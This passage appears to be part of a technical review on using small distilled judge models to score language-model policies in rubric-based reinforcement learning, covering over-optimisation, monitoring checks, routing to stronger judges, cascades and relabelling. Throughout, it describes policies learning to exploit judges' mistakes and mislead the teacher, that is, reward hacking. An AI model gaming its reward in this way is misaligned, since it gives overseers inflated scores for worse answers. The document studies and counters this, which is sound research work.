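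One answer from the policy trained on the larger probe contained repeated fragments of formatting, and GPT-4o scored it 0. That policy may have been better earlier in training, before the scores saturated, but we can't tell because the published results give GPT-4o's scores only for step 800. Grading the 100 test answers at another checkpoint would have cost about 50 cents.

### Longer training against a known teacher

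Liu and colleagues used their fine-tuned Qwen3 students as judges to train three instruction-tuned policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. The prompts came from a general collection of about 117,000 that the students had not trained on. At several points during training, both the student and its teacher, gpt-oss-120B, graded the policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

Most policies trained with students that gave a mark without reasoning eventually earned the highest possible mark from the student. The teacher's marks for these policies rose at first and then fell, and by the end of training every one was badly over-optimised, whether the student had 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters. With a larger student, the teacher's marks generally peaked higher and began to fall later.

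The decline still happened when the team added rubrics to the 14-billion-parameter student's prompt, both while training the student and while training the policy. It also happened when the team added a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, at all four strengths they tried.

Students that had learned to reproduce the teacher's long reasoning gave a different result:

| Student judge | Agreement with teacher | Teacher's marks during policy training |
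|---|---|---|
| 14B, mark only | 87.8 | Over-optimised |
| 14B, mark only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Over-optimised |
| 4B, reasoning without the teacher's examples | 85.1 | Over-optimised |
| 8B, reasoning without the teacher's examples | 86.0 | Over-optimised |
| 4B, trained on the teacher's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, trained on the teacher's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement with the teacher did not predict these outcomes. The 14-billion-parameter student with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table and still failed. Two 4-billion-parameter students differed in agreement by less than a point, but only the one trained on the teacher's reasoning produced a policy whose marks from the teacher kept rising. Liu and colleagues think the reasoning helped because it gave the student more detailed supervision than a mark alone. A student trained only on marks can learn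 shortcuts that work on ordinary responses but may fail on the unusual ones a policy soon produces during training.

The student's size and the length of its reasoning mattered too. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student that reasoned, the decline was milder but still happened. Among the 8-billion-parameter students, the one that averaged 43 tokens of reasoning led to worse over-optimisation than the one that averaged 200, and both generally fell short of the one that averaged 982. A policy trained on marks from an untuned Qwen3-4B that reasoned before marking improved little, although those marks rose quickly.

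In the successful runs, the teacher's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Part of that rise came from the policies learning to mislead the teacher too, rather than from real improvement. Rising teacher scores therefore don't reliably show that quality is improving, and a team also needs human evaluation or a different kind of test.

Running these students also took a lot of compute. The policy used four machines with eight A100 GPUs each, the judge used another four, and 1,200 steps took about 120 hours. The total was about 7,680 GPU-hours, half of them for judging. The teacher is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. An 8-billion-parameter student that writes about 1,000 tokens per response may not use much less compute than such a teacher, in which case the team might as well use the teacher.

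### Why errors among the best responses matter most

A judge can be right about most responses and still cause over-optimisation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, showed that its mistakes about the best responses do most of the damage. They considered a policy that maximises the judge's score r, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting policy π₀. The best policy under that rule is

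π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where x is the prompt and y the response. Training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. When β is 0.2, a response that scores 1 gets a factor 148 times as large as one that scores 0, so an undeserved high score does much more harm than an undeserved middling one.

Suppose that the quality of the starting policy's responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and so are the judge's scores. Let g(u) be the true quality of a response that the judge scores u. The average quality after training is then

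Q = ∫₀¹ g(u) · exp(u/β) du / [β(exp(1/β) − 1)]

The table applies this formula to three judges. Before training, the average quality is 0.50, and a smaller β means heavier optimisation.

| Judge | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders all responses correctly | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Reverses the order of the worse half | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Reverses the order of the better half | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

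Both faulty judges order three-quarters of all pairs correctly, so they would score the same on a test of pairwise accuracy. One does almost no harm, but with the other, quality rises to 0.63 and then falls back towards its starting level as optimisation continues. Liu and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with their mark-only students.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make rubrics better at telling the best answers apart. They took the two highest-scoring answers to a prompt from a pool written by strong models, had GPT-4.1 identify how they differed, and used the differences to add new criteria to the rubric or sharpen existing ones. They repeated this with further pairs. In one medical example, two answers had tied until a new criterion required the response to say that the patient needed urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them did.

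In one experiment, Qwen3-8B-Base was trained with either the original or refined rubrics, and GPT-4.1-mini graded the rollouts in both cases. On medical prompts, the policy trained with the original rubrics beat a stronger reference model in 21.7% of comparisons. With rubrics refined on four varied pairs, the policy won 34.4%, and its HealthBench score rose from 0.300 to 0.351. In longer runs, policies trained with the original rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. The refined rubrics delayed the decline until late in training but did not prevent it.

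Even after refinement, the rubrics were still poor at telling strong answers apart. Their scores matched GPT-4.1's preference for 47.9% of pairs of strong answers, up from 40.3% before refinement, compared with 69.8% for pairs of weaker answers. Ties count as wrong, so these figures can fall below 50%.

A student judge adds its own errors to those of the rubric. A team can check for the errors that matter most by measuring the student's agreement with the teacher on only the better half of each group of rollouts. This check is especially useful late in training, when most rollouts are good and the judge has to tell them apart.

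### How much the choice of judge changes the policy

Any loss from distillation should be compared with the ordinary effect of switching between large judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) measured that effect by training Qwen3-4B-Base with five existing models as judges. Each judge read the same rubrics and gave each response a single score.

| Judge | Policy's HealthBench score |
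|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.309 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |

Training on the best judge's scores improved the policy about twice as much as training on the worst judge's. GPT-4o-mini also graded the final test, which could have helped the policy trained on its scores, but the ranking stayed similar when a model from another family regraded the answers.

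A judge that worked well in one subject did not always work well in another. DeepSeek-V3.1 came a close second in medicine, but the policy trained on science prompts with it as the judge had the lowest GPQA-Diamond score of the five, 34.5%, compared with a high of 40.6%.

The judge also affected answer length. In a shorter version of the medical test that allowed about 1,000 tokens per answer, 97% of answers from the policy trained with gpt-oss-120B hit the limit, compared with 4% before training. That policy scored 0.208 on this version, below the untrained model's 0.266, although it did well with a higher limit. A student distilled from such a judge will probably also give long answers higher scores.

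*QUBRIC* (2026) found less variation. Its three judges, a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-235B and Anthropic's Sonnet, produced policies of comparable quality. Qwen3-235B gave slightly fewer groups in which every rollout passed or every rollout failed, and Sonnet favoured longer responses. Zhou and colleagues trained a different medical policy with their own five judges. The three largest produced nearly equal policies, and the two smallest produced clearly worse ones.

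So the choice of judge matters a good deal in some settings and very little in others. If a policy trained on the student's scores does two or three points worse on HealthBench than one trained on the teacher's, that gap is within the range a team might see from choosing a different large judge.

### Why the two central experiments disagree

Xie and colleagues got a good policy from a small judge that didn't reason, and Liu and colleagues found that such judges failed at every size. The experiments differ in several ways:

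| | Xie and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts graded in a full run | 25,600 | At least 1.2 million |
| Starting policy | Base model | Instruction-tuned models |
| Task | Science questions | General instructions |
| Use of the rubric | A verdict on each criterion | One mark, mostly without a rubric |
| Student's output | Probability from a probe, for the best policy | A mark, with or without reasoning |
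| Teacher's published scores | At the start and at step 800 | Throughout training |

Run length is the most likely explanation. Xie and colleagues trained for 800 steps and Liu and colleagues for 1,200, but Liu and colleagues graded at least 32 times as many rollouts per step and made four updates per step instead of one, at the same learning rate. Xie and colleagues' whole run therefore had only as many updates as the first 200 steps of Liu and colleagues' run. Liu and colleagues' mark-only students also improved their policies at first, so Xie and colleagues may have stopped while GPT-4o's score was still rising, or soon after it peaked. The starting policy adds to this effect, because a base model can gain a lot just by learning to answer the question, and even a crude judge can reward that.

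Liu and colleagues tested rubrics only with a student that gave one overall mark, which could be easier to exploit than separate verdicts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, still found over-optimisation with judges that gave separate verdicts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120B as the judge and compared the judge's verdicts with those of three stronger models.

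| Medical prompts | GPT-4o-mini | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the three models before training | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Newly passed criteria that all three models rejected | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Policy's HealthBench score | Peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain | Still rising at the end, at 0.316 |

Neither judge was distilled, but the weaker one is a useful comparison for a distilled judge. Its agreement with the stronger models was about the same as the 1.7-billion-parameter probe's agreement with GPT-4o, roughly 84% on science questions. The policy peaked at step 200, after probably about 25,000 prompts, counting repeats, whereas Xie and colleagues' policy went through 6,400 in its entire run. A longer run with the probe could well have peaked and declined too.

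The task is a weaker explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained on science prompts, where the share of newly passed criteria that all three models rejected rose from 63% to 75% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A policy can evidently still gain reward from a judge's mistakes when there are facts to check.

The output form is harder to assess because nobody has trained a policy for this long on a probe's scores. In Xie and colleagues' results, both probes overrated their policies by more than the written verdicts did. A probe also has no reasoning step, and in Liu and colleagues' experiment the teacher's reasoning separated the students that held up from those that failed.

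Even a strong judge can reward worse answers if the rubric omits qualities that matter. After training with the stronger of Mahmoud and colleagues' two judges, models that graded with the rubric preferred the trained policy, while models that graded without it preferred the starting one. The trained answers were more complete but less concise and less often factually correct. GPT-4o's scores in Xie and colleagues' experiment would not show a change like that if the rubric didn't cover it.

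A probe is therefore a reasonable choice for a run of tens of thousands of rollouts, where it has produced a policy that people preferred. In runs of a million rollouts, only distilled students that reason at length have kept the teacher's score rising, and their long reasoning loses most of a small judge's speed advantage.

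## Keeping the small judge accurate during a long run

A team usually trains its student judge once, before the run, but the policy changes at every step. The student can then become less accurate because the new responses differ from those it was trained on, and because reinforcement learning favours the responses it overrates.

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* tested nine judges trained on answers from models that solved 17–26% of a set of hard maths problems. Their accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points on answers from stronger models, which solved 42–50%. These losses show the effect of unfamiliar responses alone, because the stronger models had not been trained to score well with the judges. A policy in training is, so it could cause larger losses.

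The other cause is that the policy learns to exploit the student's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of mistake. In 36.0% of cases, the judge passed a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them. In 34.6%, it treated something unstated as stated, and in 29.4%, it accepted a related idea instead of the specific claim. These shares hardly changed during training. A team can therefore look for these mistakes before the run, split criteria that have several parts, and label extra examples of the other two kinds.

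The judge's accuracy doesn't always decline during a run. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a judge's scores with an answer key for all 25,600 responses in each run. The gap between the judge's scores and the policy's true accuracy stayed flat. But these tasks had definite answers, and 25,600 responses would cover only 50 steps in the running example of 512 rollouts per step.

### What to monitor

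The basic check has the teacher regrade a random 2% of rollouts. In the running example, that is about ten responses, or 100 verdicts, per step. At 64 cents per thousand verdicts, the check costs about 6 cents a step and $51 over 800 steps. It adds no latency because the policy update doesn't depend on the results.

Ten responses from a single step are too few to interpret, so the team should pool them over about 50 steps. Eight of the ten should come from one prompt, because measuring correlation within a group requires all the responses in that group. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) needed about 1,000 responses to measure this correlation clearly, which would take 125 steps at eight per step.

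Prompts change from step to step, which can hide a trend, so the team also needs a fixed set of held-out prompts. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested its policies this way every 20 steps. Two judges graded the test responses: GPT-4o-mini, which also provided the training rewards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token. For an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical prompts, the scores from both judges rose until about step 240, when Claude's reached 31.2%. Claude's scores then fell, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%.

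The sign of trouble is a widening gap between the two curves. A large gap alone can come from a constant error, but a constant error can't make the other judge's score fall.

The test set has to be large enough to detect the fall. Xie and colleagues used 100 test prompts, which gave a margin of error of about ±0.07. That would be small enough to detect the 21.5-point fall that Yang and colleagues saw on science prompts, but it could easily miss the 3-point fall on medical ones. With 1,000 prompts, the margin is about ±0.02, and each check costs about $6.40.

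Tracking the spread of scores within each group requires no extra grading. In one run by Wang and colleagues, all eight responses got full credit in 41.2% of groups at step 600. Many responses claimed to satisfy the rubric but left out the derivation it required, so full credit didn't necessarily mean that the policy had mastered those prompts. When the team regraded 3,082 suspicious responses, with instructions to give no credit for such claims and to quote supporting text, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

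A person could spot that pattern after reading a few responses, and can also notice faults that both judges miss. At each check, someone should read perhaps 20 responses, including random ones, the highest-scoring ones and those on which the student and teacher disagree most.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and computed

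gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with it

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers unaided. In all four runs, it peaked within 100 steps of when the score from a panel of three stronger judges did, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it. Each check takes 3,000 generated answers, about as many as six training steps. The method is promising, but it can't detect a fault that the rubric doesn't cover.

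### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A team can use the student for most verdicts and send the uncertain ones to a stronger judge. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with an 8-billion-parameter reward model that compares two responses and estimates how unlike its training data each pair is. If the estimate is above a set threshold, DeepSeek-R1 compares the pair instead. Each response's advantage is the average result of its comparisons with the others in its group.

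This measure is meant to separate unfamiliar pairs from near ties. A stronger judge may judge an unfamiliar response more accurately, but it helps little when two responses are equally good. A student's 50% probability for a criterion doesn't distinguish these cases.

The table gives the trained policies' win rates on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended instructions. The policy scored 24.5% before training.

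| Comparisons sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| 6–7% | 28.9% | 26.5% |
| 9% | 28.9% | 27.7% |
| 18% | 29.8% | 28.5% |

The policy's gains are small, and differences of a point or two may be noise, since sending a few random pairs to the better judge appeared to make the policy worse than sending none. The effect on the judge's accuracy is clearer. On RM-Bench, a test with misleading differences in style, sending the most uncertain 27% of pairs raised accuracy from 68.0% to 76.6%, compared with 73.5% for random pairs.

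Routing even a small share of cases to a stronger judge can take up much of the judging time. Xu and colleagues took 107 seconds to judge 2,985 pairs without routing and 245 seconds with 9.2% routed. In the running example, sending 10% of verdicts to the 1.3-second judge adds 666 seconds of judge time, equivalent to about 17 calls running in parallel for 40 seconds. Uncertain verdicts on the last rollout also delay the update by at least 1.3 seconds, and by much more if the stronger judge reasons at length.

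The stronger judge must also be more accurate than the small judge on the cases it receives. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) used Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, as the judge in safety training. GPT-4o-mini decided some of the cases where Jev was uncertain, but not whether a response was a refusal. On the uncertain refusal cases, GPT-4o-mini was right only 27–37% of the time.

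Routing sends the teacher only the cases where the student's confidence is low, so it can't correct mistakes the student makes with high confidence. The mistakes a policy learns to exploit may well be of this kind.

### Cascades of several judges

A cascade extends routing to several levels. For example, a 0.6-billion-parameter judge could grade everything and pass its least certain 40% to a 4-billion-parameter judge, which passes half of those to an 8-billion-parameter one. If compute is proportional to model size, the cost relative to using the largest judge for everything is

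(0.6 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 8) / 8 = 0.475

The hardest cases go through three judges in sequence, and each model has to process the response from scratch because different models can't share keys and values. The GPUs also have to hold all three models. If all three learned from the same teacher, they will probably repeat many of its mistakes.

The savings depend on how often the first judge is confident and right. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used Jev as the first judge and GPT-6 as the fallback. On 1,610 pairs of responses, this cascade sent 31% to GPT-6 and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. In a live test on 510 of those pairs, the cascade's median time was 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 seconds for GPT-6. On two harder sets of tasks, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy but sent it 74% of pairs, which cut the cost by only a quarter.

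Other judges may not be suitable as the first stage of a cascade. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a cascade that began with an open judge. The cascade sent 92–100% of cases to the stronger judge and did about as well as one that chose which cases to send at random.

A team therefore has to test the threshold on its own data. Li and colleagues found that about 100 labels per task were enough if they set the threshold cautiously to allow for sampling error. This reduced the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to 5%. In a training run, the regraded 2% supplies such labels at every step, so the team can retest the threshold as the policy changes. Confidence can become less useful during training because policies often learn to write in a more elaborate style, and Jev's confidence predicted its mistakes less well when the wrong answer was written that way.

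Shared errors limit how much any cascade can improve on a single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* looked at the 84 criteria on which Jev was most confidently wrong across seven sets of human ratings. Three language-model judges repeated its wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent of Jev's. With these judges as fallbacks, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen on the test data. However, many cascades cost less than half as much as the best language-model judge.

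A student trained on its teacher's verdicts probably shares even more of the teacher's errors. Sending cases back to the teacher can bring the rewards closer to the teacher's own, but it can't correct the teacher's mistakes.

### Combining judges and dropping disputed responses

A team can also use two judges for every response instead of choosing one for each case. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu and colleagues call their version RaRE. Each judge rates the response from 1 to 5, and its token probabilities give an average rating and a variance. The judge's weight is 1/(1 + variance), so it counts for less when its rating is uncertain.

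Suppose one judge puts all its probability on a rating of 4 and the other splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4. The second judge's average is 3 and its variance is 1, so its weight is 0.5, compared with 1 for the first judge. The combined rating is (4 + 0.5 × 3)/1.5 = 3.67, and dividing by 5 gives a reward of 0.73.

If the ratings differ by more than a set share of the scale, 30% for medical prompts, RaRE replaces the response's reward with the average for the rest of its group. Take the four rollouts with scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and suppose the judges disagree about B:

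| Rollout | Original advantage | Reward with B dropped | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.34 | 0.80 | +1.54 |
| B | +0.45 | 0.47 | 0 |
| C | −0.45 | 0.40 | −0.31 |
| D | −1.34 | 0.20 | −1.23 |

The policy now learns nothing from B. On HealthBench, the policy trained with both parts of the method scored 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. Weighting by confidence without dropping any responses gave 0.330. On GPQA-Diamond, the gain over the best single judge was 0.006, which was not statistically significant.

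The method seems sensitive to its threshold. In a smaller medical test with a different pair of judges, dropping 5% of responses raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but dropping 14% lowered it to 0.251. Dropping only 2% also lowered it, to 0.273, so some of this pattern is probably variation between runs.

If the judges run in parallel, latency equals that of the slower judge, but the number of calls doubles. Pairing the student with its teacher would eliminate all the savings from distillation. Pairing two students with different teachers would use less compute, though nobody appears to have tested this with RaRE.

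RaRE can't detect a mistake that both judges make, and it may drop a response when one judge has correctly found a serious fault. Adding a third judge may not help much. In *OSReward* (2026), a study of judges for computer-using agents, a majority vote of the three best judges was only about a point more accurate than the best one alone, because the three made mistakes on the same hard cases.

### Changing the criteria at each step

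A less resource-intensive remedy is to ignore some rubric criteria at random, which makes the student's mistakes harder to exploit but doesn't correct them. At each step, Yang and colleagues ignored 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria, dropping the same ones for every rollout in a group to keep the scores comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing at the steps where that criterion is ignored.

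Either setting raised Claude's average score for the 8-billion-parameter policy late in training from 50.4% to about 57% on science prompts, but by only 1 to 2 points on medical prompts. The science policies still fell 16 to 18 points from their peaks, so the method reduces over-optimisation but doesn't prevent it.

This adds no latency, and a team that scores each criterion in a separate call can skip the ignored ones. It does little about a mistake that affects every criterion, such as passing any answer that is on topic.

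### Relabelling during the run

All these remedies leave the student unchanged. Ye and Benton instead update it with labels for the policy's latest responses:

1. An expert grades responses from the starting policy and writes a critique of each. The small judge learns to reproduce the critiques and scores.
2. The policy trains on the small judge's scores.
3. Training stops when the expert's scores start to fall, or after a fixed number of steps.
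4. The expert grades fresh responses from the current policy.
5. The small judge trains on the new critiques, and the policy continues from where it stopped.

Qwen3-8B was trained to write short stories, with another copy of the same model as the judge. Claude Opus 4.1 took the place of a human expert. The last column gives the share of the possible improvement achieved, where 100% is the result of training directly on the expert's scores.

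| Setting | Responses graded at the start | Steps between updates | Responses graded per update | Improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 20,000 | 800 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Light | 9,000 | 500 | 4,500 | About 80% |
| Ultra-light | 3,000 | 500 | 1,500 | About 80% |

Using the small judge untrained achieved only 8%. The heavy setting needed a third as many expert grades as training on the expert directly, and the lightest needed as little as a twentieth. In a second task, writing plans for AI safety experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 achieved the full improvement with a tenth as many expert grades. The results are encouraging, but they cover only two tasks, with one or two runs per method.

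When the judge learned only the expert's scores, policies over-optimised within 200 steps of every update, even with as much freshly labelled data as in the heavy setting. Earlier students that gave only a score also failed. Probes may have the same problem because they also learn without critiques, but nobody appears to have tested a rubric probe with repeated updates.

The gain from updating a judge also depends on the training method. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, retraining on stronger responses improved accuracy by 0.3 to 2.0 points with plain supervised fine-tuning, but by 4.0 to 7.6 points with methods that also learned from examples of wrong verdicts. Continuing to train an old judge on new responses gave between half and all of the gain from starting over. Ye and Benton found that training on a small set of critiques could initially make their judge worse, so a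 team should test an updated student before using it.

#### When a teacher judge supplies the labels

The expert in these experiments was a language model, so the results apply more directly to a teacher judge than to human experts. With a teacher, the team can collect labels in minutes and doesn't have to wait for over-optimisation. Ye and Benton updated their fine-tuned judges at fixed intervals of 32,000 to 51,000 rollouts. In the running example, that is every 63 to 100 steps, or about 8 to 13 updates in an 800-step run.

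Teacher grading costs half a cent per response, so an update with 1,500 responses costs $7.50 and all the updates in a run cost about $100, compared with about $2,000 for having the teacher grade every rollout. With 166 parallel calls, the teacher can give the 15,000 verdicts for one update in about two minutes. Nine passes of fine-tuning might take another 25 minutes on 16 GPUs, though training a probe instead would take much less time. If there is spare hardware, the run can keep using the old student while the new one trains.

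Unlike human experts, though, a teacher can't correct its own mistakes, so people should grade part of each new batch, especially responses that both judges scored highly. Where one exists, the team should also use a test that needs no judge, such as multiple-choice questions.

### When to stop, relabel or continue

For the running example, a full check every 50 steps is a reasonable start. The limits below are judgement calls, not tested standards.

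| Result of the check | What to do |
|---|---|
| Both judges' scores rise, and readers find no new faults | Continue, even if the student is consistently more generous |
| The student's score rises, but the teacher's is flat for two checks | Relabel responses from the current policy and update the student |
| The teacher's score falls by more than the margin of error | Stop, return to the checkpoint with the highest teacher score, and relabel |
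| More than a quarter of groups have almost identical scores | Have the teacher regrade them. Replace the prompts if it finds no differences either, and relabel if it does |
| The teacher's score rises, but readers or an outside test find worse answers | Stop and change the rubric or the teacher, since relabelling would repeat the error |

Returning to an earlier checkpoint is safer than repairing the policy, because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse. The new student's training data should still include responses from the failed part of the run, which show what the old student overrated. In Ye and Benton's experiments, students from the second and third rounds could train a fresh policy to the full improvement, but the first-round student could not.

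The updated student must pass the same acceptance test as the original, on new responses, before it provides rewards. The team should switch students between steps so that one judge scores every rollout in a group. If the teacher's score soon falls again after two updates, more labels are unlikely to help. The team should then try a student that reasons before giving its verdict, or have the teacher grade the rest of the run.
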